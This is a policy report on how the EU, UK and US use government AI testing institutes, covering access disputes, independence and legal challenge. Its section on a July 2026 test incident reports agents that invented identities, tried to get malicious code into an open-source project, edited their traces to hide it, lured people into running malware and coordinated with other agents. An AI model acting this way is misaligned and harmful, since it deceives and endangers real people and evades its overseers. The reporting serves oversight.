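According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic in November how many safety incidents they had recently had, where the incidents had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. UK AISI has given a similar warning, so an institute's evidence could help the Commission check the companies' replies on this subject.

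As far as is publicly known, the Commission has only asked questions. It hasn't announced a test under Article 92, an order under Article 93 or a fine for a systemic-risk model. Critics want it to move faster. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI told Soares that the first three to six months "are likely to set the tone for years". An open letter described by Uuk urges EU leaders to use the full range of powers, from evaluating models to removing them from the market. Its signatories also want the EU to be able to verify companies' claims about test results, because the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves.

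In 2025, the Code's drafters wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people. They cited UK AISI as an example of how to recruit leading researchers, even though it had no regulation to enforce. The Commission has legal powers that UK AISI lacks, but it may need the same kind of staff.

### The United Kingdom

No British law puts AI models in risk classes or requires developers to submit them for testing. UK AISI can't demand access, delay a release or impose conditions. Developers mostly cooperate, however. AI minister Kanishka Narayan told Parliament on 8 July 2026 that the institute had pre-deployment access to recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI.

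A voluntary system also depends on other governments. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the Trump administration at one point blocked testing bodies outside the United States from accessing the latest frontier models. UK AISI had no legal right to demand access. By 12 October, Narayan had announced that testing had resumed, including of Google's Gemini 4 Argon. A British testing law might have strengthened the institute's position, for example by making access a condition of selling a model in the UK. But an American company facing conflicting demands from the two governments would probably have obeyed its own, and British customers would have lost the product.

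Narayan has defended the voluntary approach, but eWEEK's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reports that he said legislation could eventually be part of the government's approach. The question of whether to legislate became more pressing in late July, when agents took unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs of UK AISI's tests. In the worst case, a Mythos-powered agent invented online identities and tried, unsuccessfully, to persuade the maintainer of a real software project to accept malicious code.

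A testing law would have to define what is to be tested. eWEEK points out that Parliament could require tests of the model alone, or of an agent with tools, passwords and internet access. This matters because a model that only answers questions can't do what the July agents did. The law would also have to set out the legal consequences of a test result. If Parliament gave UK AISI a right of access but left its findings as advice, developers would have to cooperate with testing but could still ignore the report.

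The UK government's plans of October 2026 would mostly apply to AI models already in use. Narayan promised amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which mainly concerns essential services and their suppliers. The amendments would deal with reporting serious AI incidents and near misses, reducing AI-driven risk across essential services, and making sure that serious incidents can be properly reviewed. Many details were still undecided, and Narayan didn't announce compulsory tests before release.

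The bill could still make UK AISI's findings more useful. Its testers would learn from reports of real incidents which abilities cause trouble outside a simulation, and anyone reviewing an incident could check what the institute had told the developer beforehand. Neal Swaelens, who runs Manifold Security, told Infosecurity Magazine that the scheme's success would depend on which organisations it covers, what counts as "frontier" and how it defines an incident. He added that companies also need to monitor their agents, since they can't report what they haven't noticed.

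### California and New York

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires developers to write and publish their own safety frameworks. Its strictest duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU threshold. The law does not use capability tests to decide which developers it covers.

Such a company must publish a framework that explains how it sets its catastrophic-risk thresholds, which may have several tiers, and how it uses third parties to assess that risk. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results, and state the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. An institute's work could therefore appear in a legally required document. But the company doesn't have to submit its model to an institute, and officials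 don't check whether it chose the right tier.

An institute's finding might have more force after a model is released. Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. Suppose an institute sent a company a transcript of its model carrying out a certain kind of attack, and the company later wrote that the model couldn't do this. The state's attorney general could use the transcript to show that the statement was false and that the company had reason to know it. The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, which is small for a company of this size, although the publicity might do more harm.

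New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, closely follows California's SB 53. Both laws rely on the company's own framework, and neither makes a government test the basis of a risk class. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days under California's general rule, and is setting up an office in its financial regulator to oversee them. Fines can reach $3 million for a repeat violation.

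Neither state defers to federal capability tests. SB 53 lets California's emergency services office accept federal incident reporting in place of its own, but only if the federal rules are about as strict or stricter. A similar clause for tests would let a developer meet part of its state duties by showing that CAISI had assessed the model, though this would require a report that the state could read.

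Other Californian proposals relied on private testers. In its 2025 form, SB 813 would have had the state approve private bodies to certify AI models, and given developers with a certificate some protection in injury lawsuits. AB 1405 proposed that AI auditors enrol with a state agency. Under a scheme like SB 813's, a private certificate would have carried more legal weight than a government institute's findings, though certifiers could have chosen to consider those findings.

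### Bills in Congress

CAISI's mandate comes from the commerce secretary, so Lutnick could change its name and priorities with a statement. De Mooy reports that days after Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the administration also told the centre to stop publishing its assessments. Congress could prevent such changes by writing the centre's duties into law, including a duty to report its results.

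De Mooy names two bills that would add to federal oversight. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would require transparency, independent audits and security testing for frontier systems, and uses a computing threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The AI Incident Reporting Act would require the Commerce Department to tell congressional leaders and the relevant committees when it receives a report of a serious incident. Her short summary doesn't mention a role for CAISI in classifying models. The centre is part of the Commerce Department, so the department might well ask it to examine incidents, but wouldn't have to unless Congress required it.

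A law that requires testing would also leave open whose results count. If Congress let developers choose among private auditors, CAISI might end up writing the standards for audits while others produced the findings. That would suit a centre inside a standards body, but the classified knowledge that only government testers have would then have less influence on the outcome. De Mooy suggests that Congress could publish the level of capability that triggers a review but keep the test itself classified. American export controls have worked this way for decades, using published thresholds, such as the bit length of encryption, while officials kept their assessment methods secret.

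### The schemes side by side

| Jurisdiction | Legal class | Accepted evidence | Decider | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, AI Act | Systemic-risk model | Training computation, capability evaluations and other criteria such as number of users | The Commission, if the developer contests the class or fails to notify | Duties to assess and reduce risk; possible tests, withdrawal and fines |
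| EU, Code of Practice (voluntary) | Tiers that each signatory defines | The signatory's tests and, with exceptions, independent external evaluations | The signatory | The safeguards it has set for that tier |
| UK | None | UK AISI's findings, as advice only | The developer | None in law |
| US, federal | Covered frontier model | A classified cyber benchmark | The NSA's director, on the usual reading of the order | Early government access, if the developer agrees |
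| California | Large developer of a frontier model | Training computation and company revenue | The developer applies the figures; the attorney general enforces them | A published framework, reports on tests and incidents, and penalties for violations |
| New York, from January 2027 | Much the same as California's | Much the same as California's | The developer, with oversight by a state office | Similar duties, faster incident reports and higher maximum fines |

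## Do the institutes have the access, security and independence the task needs?

UK AISI and CAISI can test an unreleased model only if its developer chooses to supply it. In the second half of 2026, UK AISI lacked access to one of the strongest American models, and it paused its riskiest cyber tests after agents it was testing acted against real people. CAISI was short of money, had no permanent director and was becoming more closely tied to the White House.

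### How UK AISI lost access and got it back

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 only to approved partners on 1 September 2026. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, citing the Financial Times, reports that the company declined to submit the model to UK AISI before release but gave it to similar American organisations. It was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release tests.

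UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, confirmed in a letter to a parliamentary committee that the institute had not received the model. According to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, Anthropic said only that a set of American organisations had it. The company gave no public reason for leaving out UK AISI. Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a Russian-language account of the Financial Times story, reports that some British officials suspected Washington had requested the exclusion but had no confirmation. The US government had temporarily barred foreigners from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5 less than three months earlier, so Anthropic may also have acted out of caution.

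On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from UK AISI until the US government had reviewed them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) traces the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates cyber policy for the president. An unnamed senior US official told Politico that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model". But UK AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release a few weeks earlier, which is hard to reconcile with that policy unless US officials had already finished their own review.

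A British official confirmed the Politico report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. In its public statement, the British government said only that UK AISI was still working closely with the US government and the companies.

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the White House had changed its mind. The next day, AI minister Kanishka Narayan announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Indian Express notes that ministers had never confirmed a wider loss of access, and that Narayan didn't name all the models. The test of Google's model is weak evidence that the hold had ended, because the reported request didn't mention Google. UK AISI's December results for GPT-6.2 Astra are better evidence, at least for OpenAI, because the company's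 safeguards were off during those tests.

| Event | What officials confirmed | What rests on press reports |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 | UK AISI's director said the institute did not have it | That the US government may have asked Anthropic to withhold it |
| The hold on new models | A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, but no minister did so publicly | Which White House office made the request, and why |
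| The return of access | Narayan said UK AISI was testing the latest models | That the White House had reversed its policy after Narayan lobbied for it |

Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that UK AISI's access returned after 17 days. That is the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports, and the hold may have begun before it became public. If Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 for the same reason, the hold began more than three weeks before the Politico story appeared.

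### What a gap in testing does to a classification

An official who gets no test result learns nothing about the model, so in the earlier example the chance of a dangerous capability stays at 30%. A negative result would have lowered it to 11% or 26%, depending on the quality of the test. Other people may wrongly take the institute's silence to mean that it tested the model and found nothing. The public learned from a newspaper and a letter to Parliament that UK AISI had not tested Mythos 5.1, and might easily never have found out.

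A gap in access causes more trouble if a rule makes an institute's finding a condition of classification. The decision-maker could wait for the result, but then the White House could delay a British classification by holding back the model. Classifying the model without the test would avoid the delay, but developers would have less reason to arrange access in time. The decision-maker could also reuse the result for an earlier version, but that result may seriously understate what the new version can do, since a newer checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview completed a range that the earlier one had failed.

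A seventeen-day hold could use up the whole period between finishing a model and releasing it, when a finding might still change the release. Anthropic and OpenAI had released three new models, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, two days before Politico's story.

After a public release, UK AISI can test the ordinary product as any customer could, but it still needs the developer's help to test a version with fewer safeguards. It could not test Mythos 5.1 as a customer, because Anthropic had given the model only to selected American organisations. The models that governments and developers guard most closely are likely to be the most dangerous, so the institutes will tend to lack access to the models whose classification matters most.

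De Zoete told the committee that UK AISI could still test "a range of models that represent industry-wide capability jumps". This is a reasonable answer if the institute's job is to tell ministers how fast AI is advancing, because it can learn about as much about that from testing GPT-6 Astra as from testing Mythos 5.1. But testing other models doesn't help anyone decide which tier Mythos 5.1 belongs in. And because CAISSI no longer publishes its results, a model that UK AISI can't test may have no public government assessment.

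### The July 2026 incident

Even when developers provide a model, the institute has to keep it secure, often with the model's safeguards turned off. Testers may also need access to internal details that would be valuable to a thief. RUSI (2026), a paper from the Royal United Services Institute, a London defence think tank, draws on 39 experts to relate different kinds of access to their security risks.

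In late July 2026, UK AISI compared a new cyber range with an existing one by running seven models on them, 122 times in total. Staff had given the agents access to the live internet and turned off the developers' cyber classifiers. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one run.

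Most of the trouble came from a single Mythos 5 agent that tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities, and used those identities to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also sent people messages and files meant to make them, or their AI coding tools, run malicious code.

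One agent left messages on GitHub, the website that hosted the project, offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. Later agents found and used the accounts and files it had left behind. Nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs went wrong, compared with one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35, but the runs were not independent, so these fractions are not reliable estimates of how often each model does this.

The attempts failed, and UK AISI found no resulting harm. A maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it in an isolated environment. The institute admitted that in several cases the attempts only narrowly failed and that people's vigilance, not a technical barrier, had prevented a worse outcome.

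Staff had given the agents internet access, so the agents did not break out of their sandbox. Staff had neither told them to deceive anyone nor told them not to. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude that it had to go beyond its task to solve the challenge. The mistake can't fully explain the behaviour, because agents did the same in some runs with correct instructions. UK AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier, weaker models and, by its own account, did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved.

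The institute was also slow to notice. The unsanctioned actions started on 25 July, and the institute had no system for monitoring the test live. On 28 July, the security team saw data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from, and staff shut down the runs within an hour. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the NCSC, said after this and similar incidents that detecting a problem afterwards would not be enough.

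Private testers had similar failures. Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its cyber test runs and found three incidents in which a model had got into a real organisation's systems. The testing company Irregular had provided the environment, which should have been sealed off from the internet but wasn't. OpenAI reported the same kind of fault in Irregular's tests of its models. UK AISI was therefore not unusually careless for its field, but a government body that asks companies for their most dangerous models with the safeguards off needs to do better than usual practice.

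### The pause and the repairs

UK AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests and promised that, before resuming them, it would tighten limits on internet access, add monitoring that can flag or block actions as they happen, and review how it designs tests. On 1 October, it announced that it had made all three changes, with help from the NCSC, and could resume most of its testing. It described this as the first phase of the work.

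Outsiders rely mainly on the institute's own assurance that the repairs are good enough. In August it said it intended to have METR carry out an independent review, though they had not yet agreed on its scope. The institute has since published its own study of why Mythos 5 pursued the attack.

The pause overlapped with the release of GPT-6 Astra in early September. UK AISI tested Astra before release, but the results it published that month came from its supply-chain simulation. It published Astra's results on the Zero Energy range on 1 December, almost three months after the launch. The pause may have contributed to that delay. If so, the institute's own security problem affected the public evidence much as a refusal of access would have.

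### Realistic tests and safe ones

UK AISI had a good reason to allow internet access. Real attackers have it, so a test that allows it gives better evidence for a classification that depends on a model's maximum capability.

The open test in July also showed that agents would deceive real people without being told to, which a sealed test could not have shown. But UK AISI discovered this by accident, and the people deceived had not agreed to take part, so it could hardly repeat the experiment on purpose.

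Several compromises are possible, and each loses some realism. Testers can let agents reach only an approved list of websites, but an inventive attacker might use one that isn't on the list. They can keep local copies of common tools. That would have met much of the need in July, because UK AISI had opened the connection so that agents could download what the task required. Or they can simulate the outside world, as UK AISI did for Astra, though a model may detect the simulation.

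Models may not behave better when they recognise that a target is real. In the incidents Anthropic reviewed, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached real systems and kept attacking. Mythos 5 noted that its actions would be a real attack, then concluded that it was in a simulation. Only the newest model, an internal prototype, decided that the target was real and stopped, and Anthropic thought even this model had gone too far. Testers therefore can't rely on a model's own judgement to keep a realistic test safe.

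UK AISI now requires staff to justify internet access for each test instead of granting it by default. This seems the right rule, but it makes results harder to compare. If one model took a test with open access in July and another took it with restricted access in October, the second might score lower because of the restrictions. An official could then put the models in different risk tiers by mistake, and could not tell from the scores alone unless the institute reported the network conditions for both tests.

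The US government has also responded to the summer's incidents. On 16 October, CAISSI, the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center and CISA published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. According to The Vanguard USA, the agencies advise these organisations to give agents only the access they need, test their monitoring, prepare to shut agents down, and preserve evidence for an investigation. They say senior leaders should be satisfied with the level of risk before work starts or resumes. They also want organisations to share what they learn with the government and, where appropriate, the public.

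The guidance covers significant actions that an agent takes without instruction and that break an operator's limits, including implicit ones. That wording would probably cover the July incident, even though UK AISI had not expressly forbidden what the agents did. The agencies recommend a strict list of permitted network connections, so they lean towards containment over realism. But the guidance is voluntary, and a developer that supplies a model to a tester would have to check for itself whether the tester follows it.

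### CAISSI's money and leadership

CAISSI has better access to American models than UK AISI does, but far fewer resources. Garance Burke of the Associated Press, in the November 2026 article carried by ABC News, puts CAISSI's budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's. CAISSI can afford cyber tests on that budget, but one laboratory trial like that of Hong and colleagues, at $1.9 million, would take nearly a fifth of it, and the two a year that METR suggests would take almost two-fifths.

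The centre can make up for some of this by working with others. Scale AI built the DualChem benchmark with the centre, and staff from other agencies can join its tests. But it would then depend on those partners for evidence it might want to check independently.

CAISI has also lacked stable leadership. The government hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. Since then, the head of NIST, CAISI's parent agency, has also served as acting director. This matters for independence because a director sometimes has to give a powerful company or a cabinet secretary an unwelcome result, which is harder for someone doing the job part-time, especially after a predecessor was fired within days.

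### Two readings of the move towards the White House

Two former government officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The two former officials spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The White House didn't answer specific questions about the centre.

An earlier report supports this. According to CNA, the news website The Information reported in October a plan to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would answer to Michael Kratsios, head of its science and technology office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. The stated reason was poor coordination with the Commerce Department. A senior department official said that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited the two men six months earlier to help manage the centre.

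Cairncross runs the office that reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold models from UK AISI. If both reports are right, the same White House office has a say in whether foreign testers see a new model and helps manage the American testers.

Critics told the Associated Press they fear that political officials might alter or tone down findings to please the technology industry. Pressure could also work against a company. In June, White House officials distrusted Anthropic for reasons that had little to do with any test, and testers who reported to those officials might feel expected to find fault with its models. There is no public evidence that anyone has changed a finding in either direction.

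Others think being closer to the president could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. It needs a stronger position, because Trump's June order guarantees CAISSI no say in which models the government designates as covered frontier models, and the centre had its greatest known influence when senior officials wanted its opinion of Anthropic's repairs. Working beside the people who make such decisions may help staff persuade them to take a dangerous result seriously.

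Both readings could be right. CAISSI's findings might carry more weight with the government while becoming less credible to everyone else. Developers would have more reason to suspect political influence behind bad results, and foreign governments behind good ones.

Publishing CAISSI's scores and methods would help settle the question, because outsiders could compare them with those of UK AISI or private testers and notice results that looked too lenient or too harsh. Members of Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped. More funding and a permanent director would suggest that the White House wanted a stronger centre, but neither had arrived when the Associated Press published its account in November.

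### UK AISI's ministry and its suppliers

UK AISI isn't independent of politicians either. It is part of the science and technology ministry, and its minister speaks for it. After the July incident, Narayan told The Indian Express that the institute had caught the agents' actions and "stopped it quickly". That is true of the hour after the alert but leaves out the three days before it. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, has also used the institute to support his case that Britain can be an honest broker between other countries on AI, which gives ministers a reason to avoid quarrels with Washington and the American companies.

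UK AISI's publications suggest that this has not stopped it from reporting unwelcome findings. It disclosed its own security failure within about a week. On 28 September, four days after the news of the White House's request, it published the finding that GPT-6 Astra had attacked outsiders in simulation, even though it had good reason at that moment not to annoy an American developer. These disclosures are real evidence of independence, although outsiders still can't see which tests the institute decided not to run or which results it kept private.

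Its greater weakness is that it has no legal right to test models and so depends on companies' goodwill. A company that dislikes a finding can refuse access to its next model without giving a reason. Since the September hold, access has also depended on the company's own government, which can ask it to withhold a model it is willing to share.

This dependence may also affect what the institute is willing to ask for. UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published the day Narayan announced the return of access, says the institute is not seeking to impose requirements on developers. That fits its role as a research body, and it may well believe that voluntary standards work better. But an institute that needs the companies' permission to do its job would find it awkward to argue for anything stricter.

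Narayan was confident that UK AISI would be able to test the latest models, but cautious about how long the new arrangement would last. He told Bloomberg, in an interview carried by NDTV Profit, that a country reliant on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

Cavanaugh and Camilleri want UK AISI to do more work that doesn't depend on early access, such as helping private British testing firms become trusted providers and researching ways to verify what AI systems do. This would give the institute a secure role if developers or the White House shut it out again. This work would not replace the lost tests, because private firms would also need a developer's permission to examine a model before its release.

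## Can an assessment be inspected, challenged or relied on in law?

Outsiders can see very little of the US government's assessments. A developer that disagrees with an institute's finding may be unable to appeal until an official acts on it. No court is known to have ruled on an institute's assessment of an AI model, so lawyers would have to argue by analogy from older cases about vaccines, aircraft, fishing boats and breast implants, and a judge could decide that AI testing is different.

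### The lawsuit over the American framework

The White House planned to share the details of its August 2026 framework only with participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, requested the documents under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) sets out the group's argument that the government is choosing which products companies may release, with no oversight from Congress or the public.

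The group wanted a court order by 30 September for everything that wasn't classified, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. It later narrowed its request to the framework's text, the documents naming the trusted partners, the legal authority for the scheme, and the terms for joining GOLD EAGLE, a related government clearinghouse.

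On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director refused to release anything, despite an agreement struck in September, as reported in The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The fullest public account is Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), a blog post that summarises the government's letter and its index of the documents. The government found 30 records, 60 pages in all:

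| Record | Pages | Date | Grounds for refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | 31 July 2026 | National security, another statute, privileged communications |
| Draft executive order on AI security | 7 | 24 May 2026 | Privileged communications |
| 28 messages to AI companies naming trusted partners | 46 | 25 June to 17 September 2026 | National security, another statute, commercial confidentiality |

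The messages in this index concern partners cleared for early access to a covered model, so officials seem to have treated at least one model as covered, though the government has not announced this. The earliest message predates the framework by five weeks, which suggests that officials were approving partners before they had finished writing the rules. The only record the government offered on its legal authority is a draft of an executive order.

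Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the refusal. Some of the government's grounds look stronger than others. The national security exemption covers only information that officials have properly classified. In August, The Next Web reported that the benchmarks and thresholds were classified but the framework was not. A White House spokesperson seemed to agree, telling reporters that "Just because things are unclassified, that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them". Officials can classify a document after someone has requested it, but President Obama's 2009 order on classified information requires a senior official to take part and to consider each document separately. Officials would also have to explain why a document they had already discussed with several companies would cause "grave damage" if others read it.

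The privilege for internal deliberation fits the draft order well but a finished framework less well, because the Supreme Court held in *NLRB v. Sears* (1975) that agencies can't use the privilege to hide the rules they actually apply. The White House may have a stronger claim under the separate privilege for communications with the president. It cites the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects information about cyber threats and defences that companies share with the government. It is not obvious that a list of customers is either kind of information.

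The commercial exemption is the government's best argument for withholding the partners' names, which it says come from confidential customer lists. Companies usually keep such lists private. Judges also tend to defer to officials on classification, so the group probably has a better chance of getting parts of the framework than everything it asked for.

### Publishing the threshold but not the test

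There are good reasons to keep some of this secret. Hickok (2026) acknowledges in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* that a classified benchmark stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect. Developers could also train a model on a published benchmark, or tune it to score just below the threshold. A Semafor columnist writes that the framework's real use is to give the US government a head start on new cyber capabilities, which any government would want to keep private.

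These reasons justify hiding the tests much more strongly than hiding the rules. If the government announced that a model is covered when it can take over a defended company network without human help, a developer could roughly predict whether its next model would be covered. An attacker would learn nothing from the announcement about which software flaws the NSA knows.

De Mooy proposes publishing more than the threshold. Each review would end in one of five ways: release, release with conditions, limited deployment, a delay of fixed length, or a restriction under a named law. Officials would give written reasons, and if they ran out of time, the developer could go ahead. The government would publish yearly figures on how many models it had reviewed, how long the reviews took and what it decided.

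Smaller companies have the most to gain from published rules. Americans for Responsible Innovation, the Center for Democracy and Technology and 26 other groups (2026) told Trump in an open letter that a framework shared only with the largest companies would disadvantage small and open-source developers. They accepted that he might have good reason to withhold parts of the framework. Their demand has support beyond one party, with signatories ranging from the free-market Americans for Prosperity to the left-leaning Center for American Progress.

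Even if the threshold were published, a developer could not check whether officials had measured its model correctly. Someone outside the testing team, with a security clearance and enough technical knowledge, would have to review the secret evidence. De Mooy's plan includes an appeal to another government authority, which could review the evidence if it had staff with that clearance and knowledge.

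### Company secrets

A tester with deep access may also learn a developer's secrets, such as how its filters work or the instructions behind its product, which a rival or an attacker would value. An American official who discloses a company's trade secrets without legal authority commits a crime, and the company can sue to stop an agency from releasing them.

UK AISI is part of a ministry, so the Freedom of Information Act 2000 covers it. Officials who refuse a request on commercial grounds must show that secrecy serves the public interest better than disclosure. The Act completely exempts information from the intelligence agencies, so officials don't have to show this when they withhold it. The NCSC is part of one of those agencies, GCHQ, and helped review the design of the Zero Energy range. Nobody could therefore use the Act to obtain the NCSC's comments, although UK AISI chose to publish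 a good deal about the range. In the EU, the AI Act requires the Commission and those who help enforce it to protect trade secrets, including source code.

These laws protect the details of a model much more clearly than conclusions about it. Once a model is on sale, it is hard to see how a result such as "three takeovers in ten attempts" could be a trade secret. An institute could usually publish that result, the model version tested and the computing budget without revealing how the model works, unless it had agreed with the developer to keep them private.

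### What a developer could contest

| What the developer disputes | Where it could go | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| A test report by the American centre | Federal court | The report has no legal effect |
| Designation as a covered frontier model | Federal court | The scheme is voluntary on paper |
| An American export order | Federal court | Congress has excluded ordinary review |
| A UK AISI report | The High Court | There may be no decision to overturn |
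| A decision by the European Commission | The EU's General Court | Judges defer on complex technical questions |

In the United States, companies normally challenge an agency's decision under the Administrative Procedure Act. A judge can overturn a decision that is "arbitrary" or "capricious", for example because the agency ignored important evidence or didn't explain its reasoning. But the Act generally covers only final action, and the Supreme Court held in *Bennett v. Spear* (1997) that a final action must have legal consequences. A report that the imaginary model Larch took over a test network three times in ten has no legal consequences, so the Act generally wouldn't cover it.

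The tobacco industry lost a similar case. In the early 1990s the Environmental Protection Agency classified second-hand smoke as a known human carcinogen. Tobacco companies sued, arguing that the science was bad, and a trial judge agreed. In *Flue-Cured Tobacco Cooperative v. EPA* (2002), an appeals court dismissed the case because the report did not require anyone to do anything, even though others had restricted smoking because of it. Larch's developer would probably lose for the same reason, even if every customer cancelled after reading the institute's report.

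An NSA designation is less clear-cut. Trump's order says it creates no right anyone can enforce against the government, and developers take part voluntarily. A legal commentary on Mondaq argues that participation may be close to mandatory in practice, because a company that refuses risks damage to its reputation and closer national security scrutiny. A developer could argue that this pressure gives a designation legal effect, but the tobacco companies also complained of pressure. The developer's case would be stronger if an agency later denied it a licence because of the designation.

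### Export controls and constitutional claims

Congress has shielded most export-control decisions, such as the June order against Anthropic, from ordinary review. Under Section 4821 of Title 50, printed in Justia's *2024 U.S. Code* (2024), export-control functions "shall not be subject to" the main parts of the Administrative Procedure Act, with two exceptions, both concerning penalties. If Anthropic had ignored Lutnick's letter and been fined, it could have had a hearing and then gone to court. By obeying, it gave up the route to court that the law best protects. The 1979 export law had a similar exclusion, according to a volume from the National Academies Press, so Congress did not design this one for AI.

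A developer can still claim that the department went beyond its powers altogether, though courts accept this only in extreme cases. It can also claim that the order violates the Constitution. In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), the Supreme Court held that a statute does not bar courts from hearing constitutional claims unless Congress has clearly said so.

*Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014) may be the most useful precedent for a developer that wants to see a test report. President Obama had ordered a Chinese-owned company to sell its wind farms near a naval site, and the law barred courts from reviewing his decision. The appeals court in Washington still held that the company should have seen the unclassified evidence and had a chance to answer it. A developer could ask for the unclassified part of a test report on the same basis but would probably not get the NSA's secret benchmark.

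No court has applied these rules to an order restricting an AI model's release. Legion, a legal technology company with programmers in Canada, sued over the June order and called the harm to its business "immediate, irreparable and existential", according to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*. *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026) reports that Legion dropped the case in early July after the government withdrew the order. Anthropic had a more direct claim but is not known to have sued, and it said it was "grateful to the administration" while Legion's case was pending. A developer has a strong reason not to sue the government if it needs the government's approval for its next release.

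Anthropic did sue the government in a separate dispute, over military contracts. The Department of War had excluded Anthropic's Claude models from its supply chain after the company refused to drop limits on their use for surveillance and autonomous weapons. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), two of three judges upheld the exclusion. They rejected Anthropic's claim that the procedure was unfair because the department had promptly given its reasons and then let the company respond. They also found that the department had acted because of a contract term, not to punish Anthropic for its views on AI regulation.

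A month earlier, a judge in California had ruled for Anthropic on a related designation under a narrower law. She found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against the company for speaking out, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Anthropic has asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*).

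Neither case was decided on an institute's test, but they suggest which arguments might work. A complaint about procedure is weak once the agency has given its reasons and listened to a reply. A developer might do better with evidence that officials used a poor test result as an excuse to punish it.

The D.C. Circuit's reasoning could also make a good safety result count against a developer. The court held that training a model to refuse certain tasks counts as "manipulating" it under the supply-chain law, whatever the company's motive (National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*). An institute's finding that a model reliably refuses dangerous requests could therefore help a department argue that the model won't follow instructions. Judge Henderson dissented because she thought Congress meant the law for foreign saboteurs, not for an American company that is open about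 its safeguards (MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*).

### Judicial review and closed hearings in Britain

A developer could ask the High Court to review a UK AISI report, but would normally have to do so within three months. The judge would consider whether the institute had acted lawfully, rationally and fairly, but not whether it was right about the model.

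A developer's best argument against an assessment is probably that the process was unfair. In *Re Pergamon Press* (1971), the Court of Appeal held that inspectors investigating a company had to tell people what criticisms they faced and let them answer, because a report can ruin someone even if it has no legal force. UK AISI could meet a similar duty by showing the developer a draft. Challenging the science would be harder, since English courts give expert bodies a lot of freedom in technical judgements.

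If the evidence were secret, ministers could ask for a closed hearing under the Justice and Security Act 2013. The judge would see the evidence, but the developer and its lawyers would not. A security-cleared barrister, called a special advocate, would represent the developer's interests but normally couldn't discuss the case with the developer after reading the secret material. This would be a particular handicap in a dispute about testing, because the developer's engineers are most likely to notice that a tester had set up the model badly. The judge can order the government to provide a summary of the evidence, which might reveal that the tester used the wrong model version but perhaps not a subtler mistake.

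### A European decision based on a foreign report

A Commission decision to designate or restrict a model has legal effects, so it is easier to challenge. The developer would have two months to challenge it in the General Court. The judges would check whether the evidence was accurate, reliable and sufficient for the conclusion, but they would not repeat a complex technical assessment.

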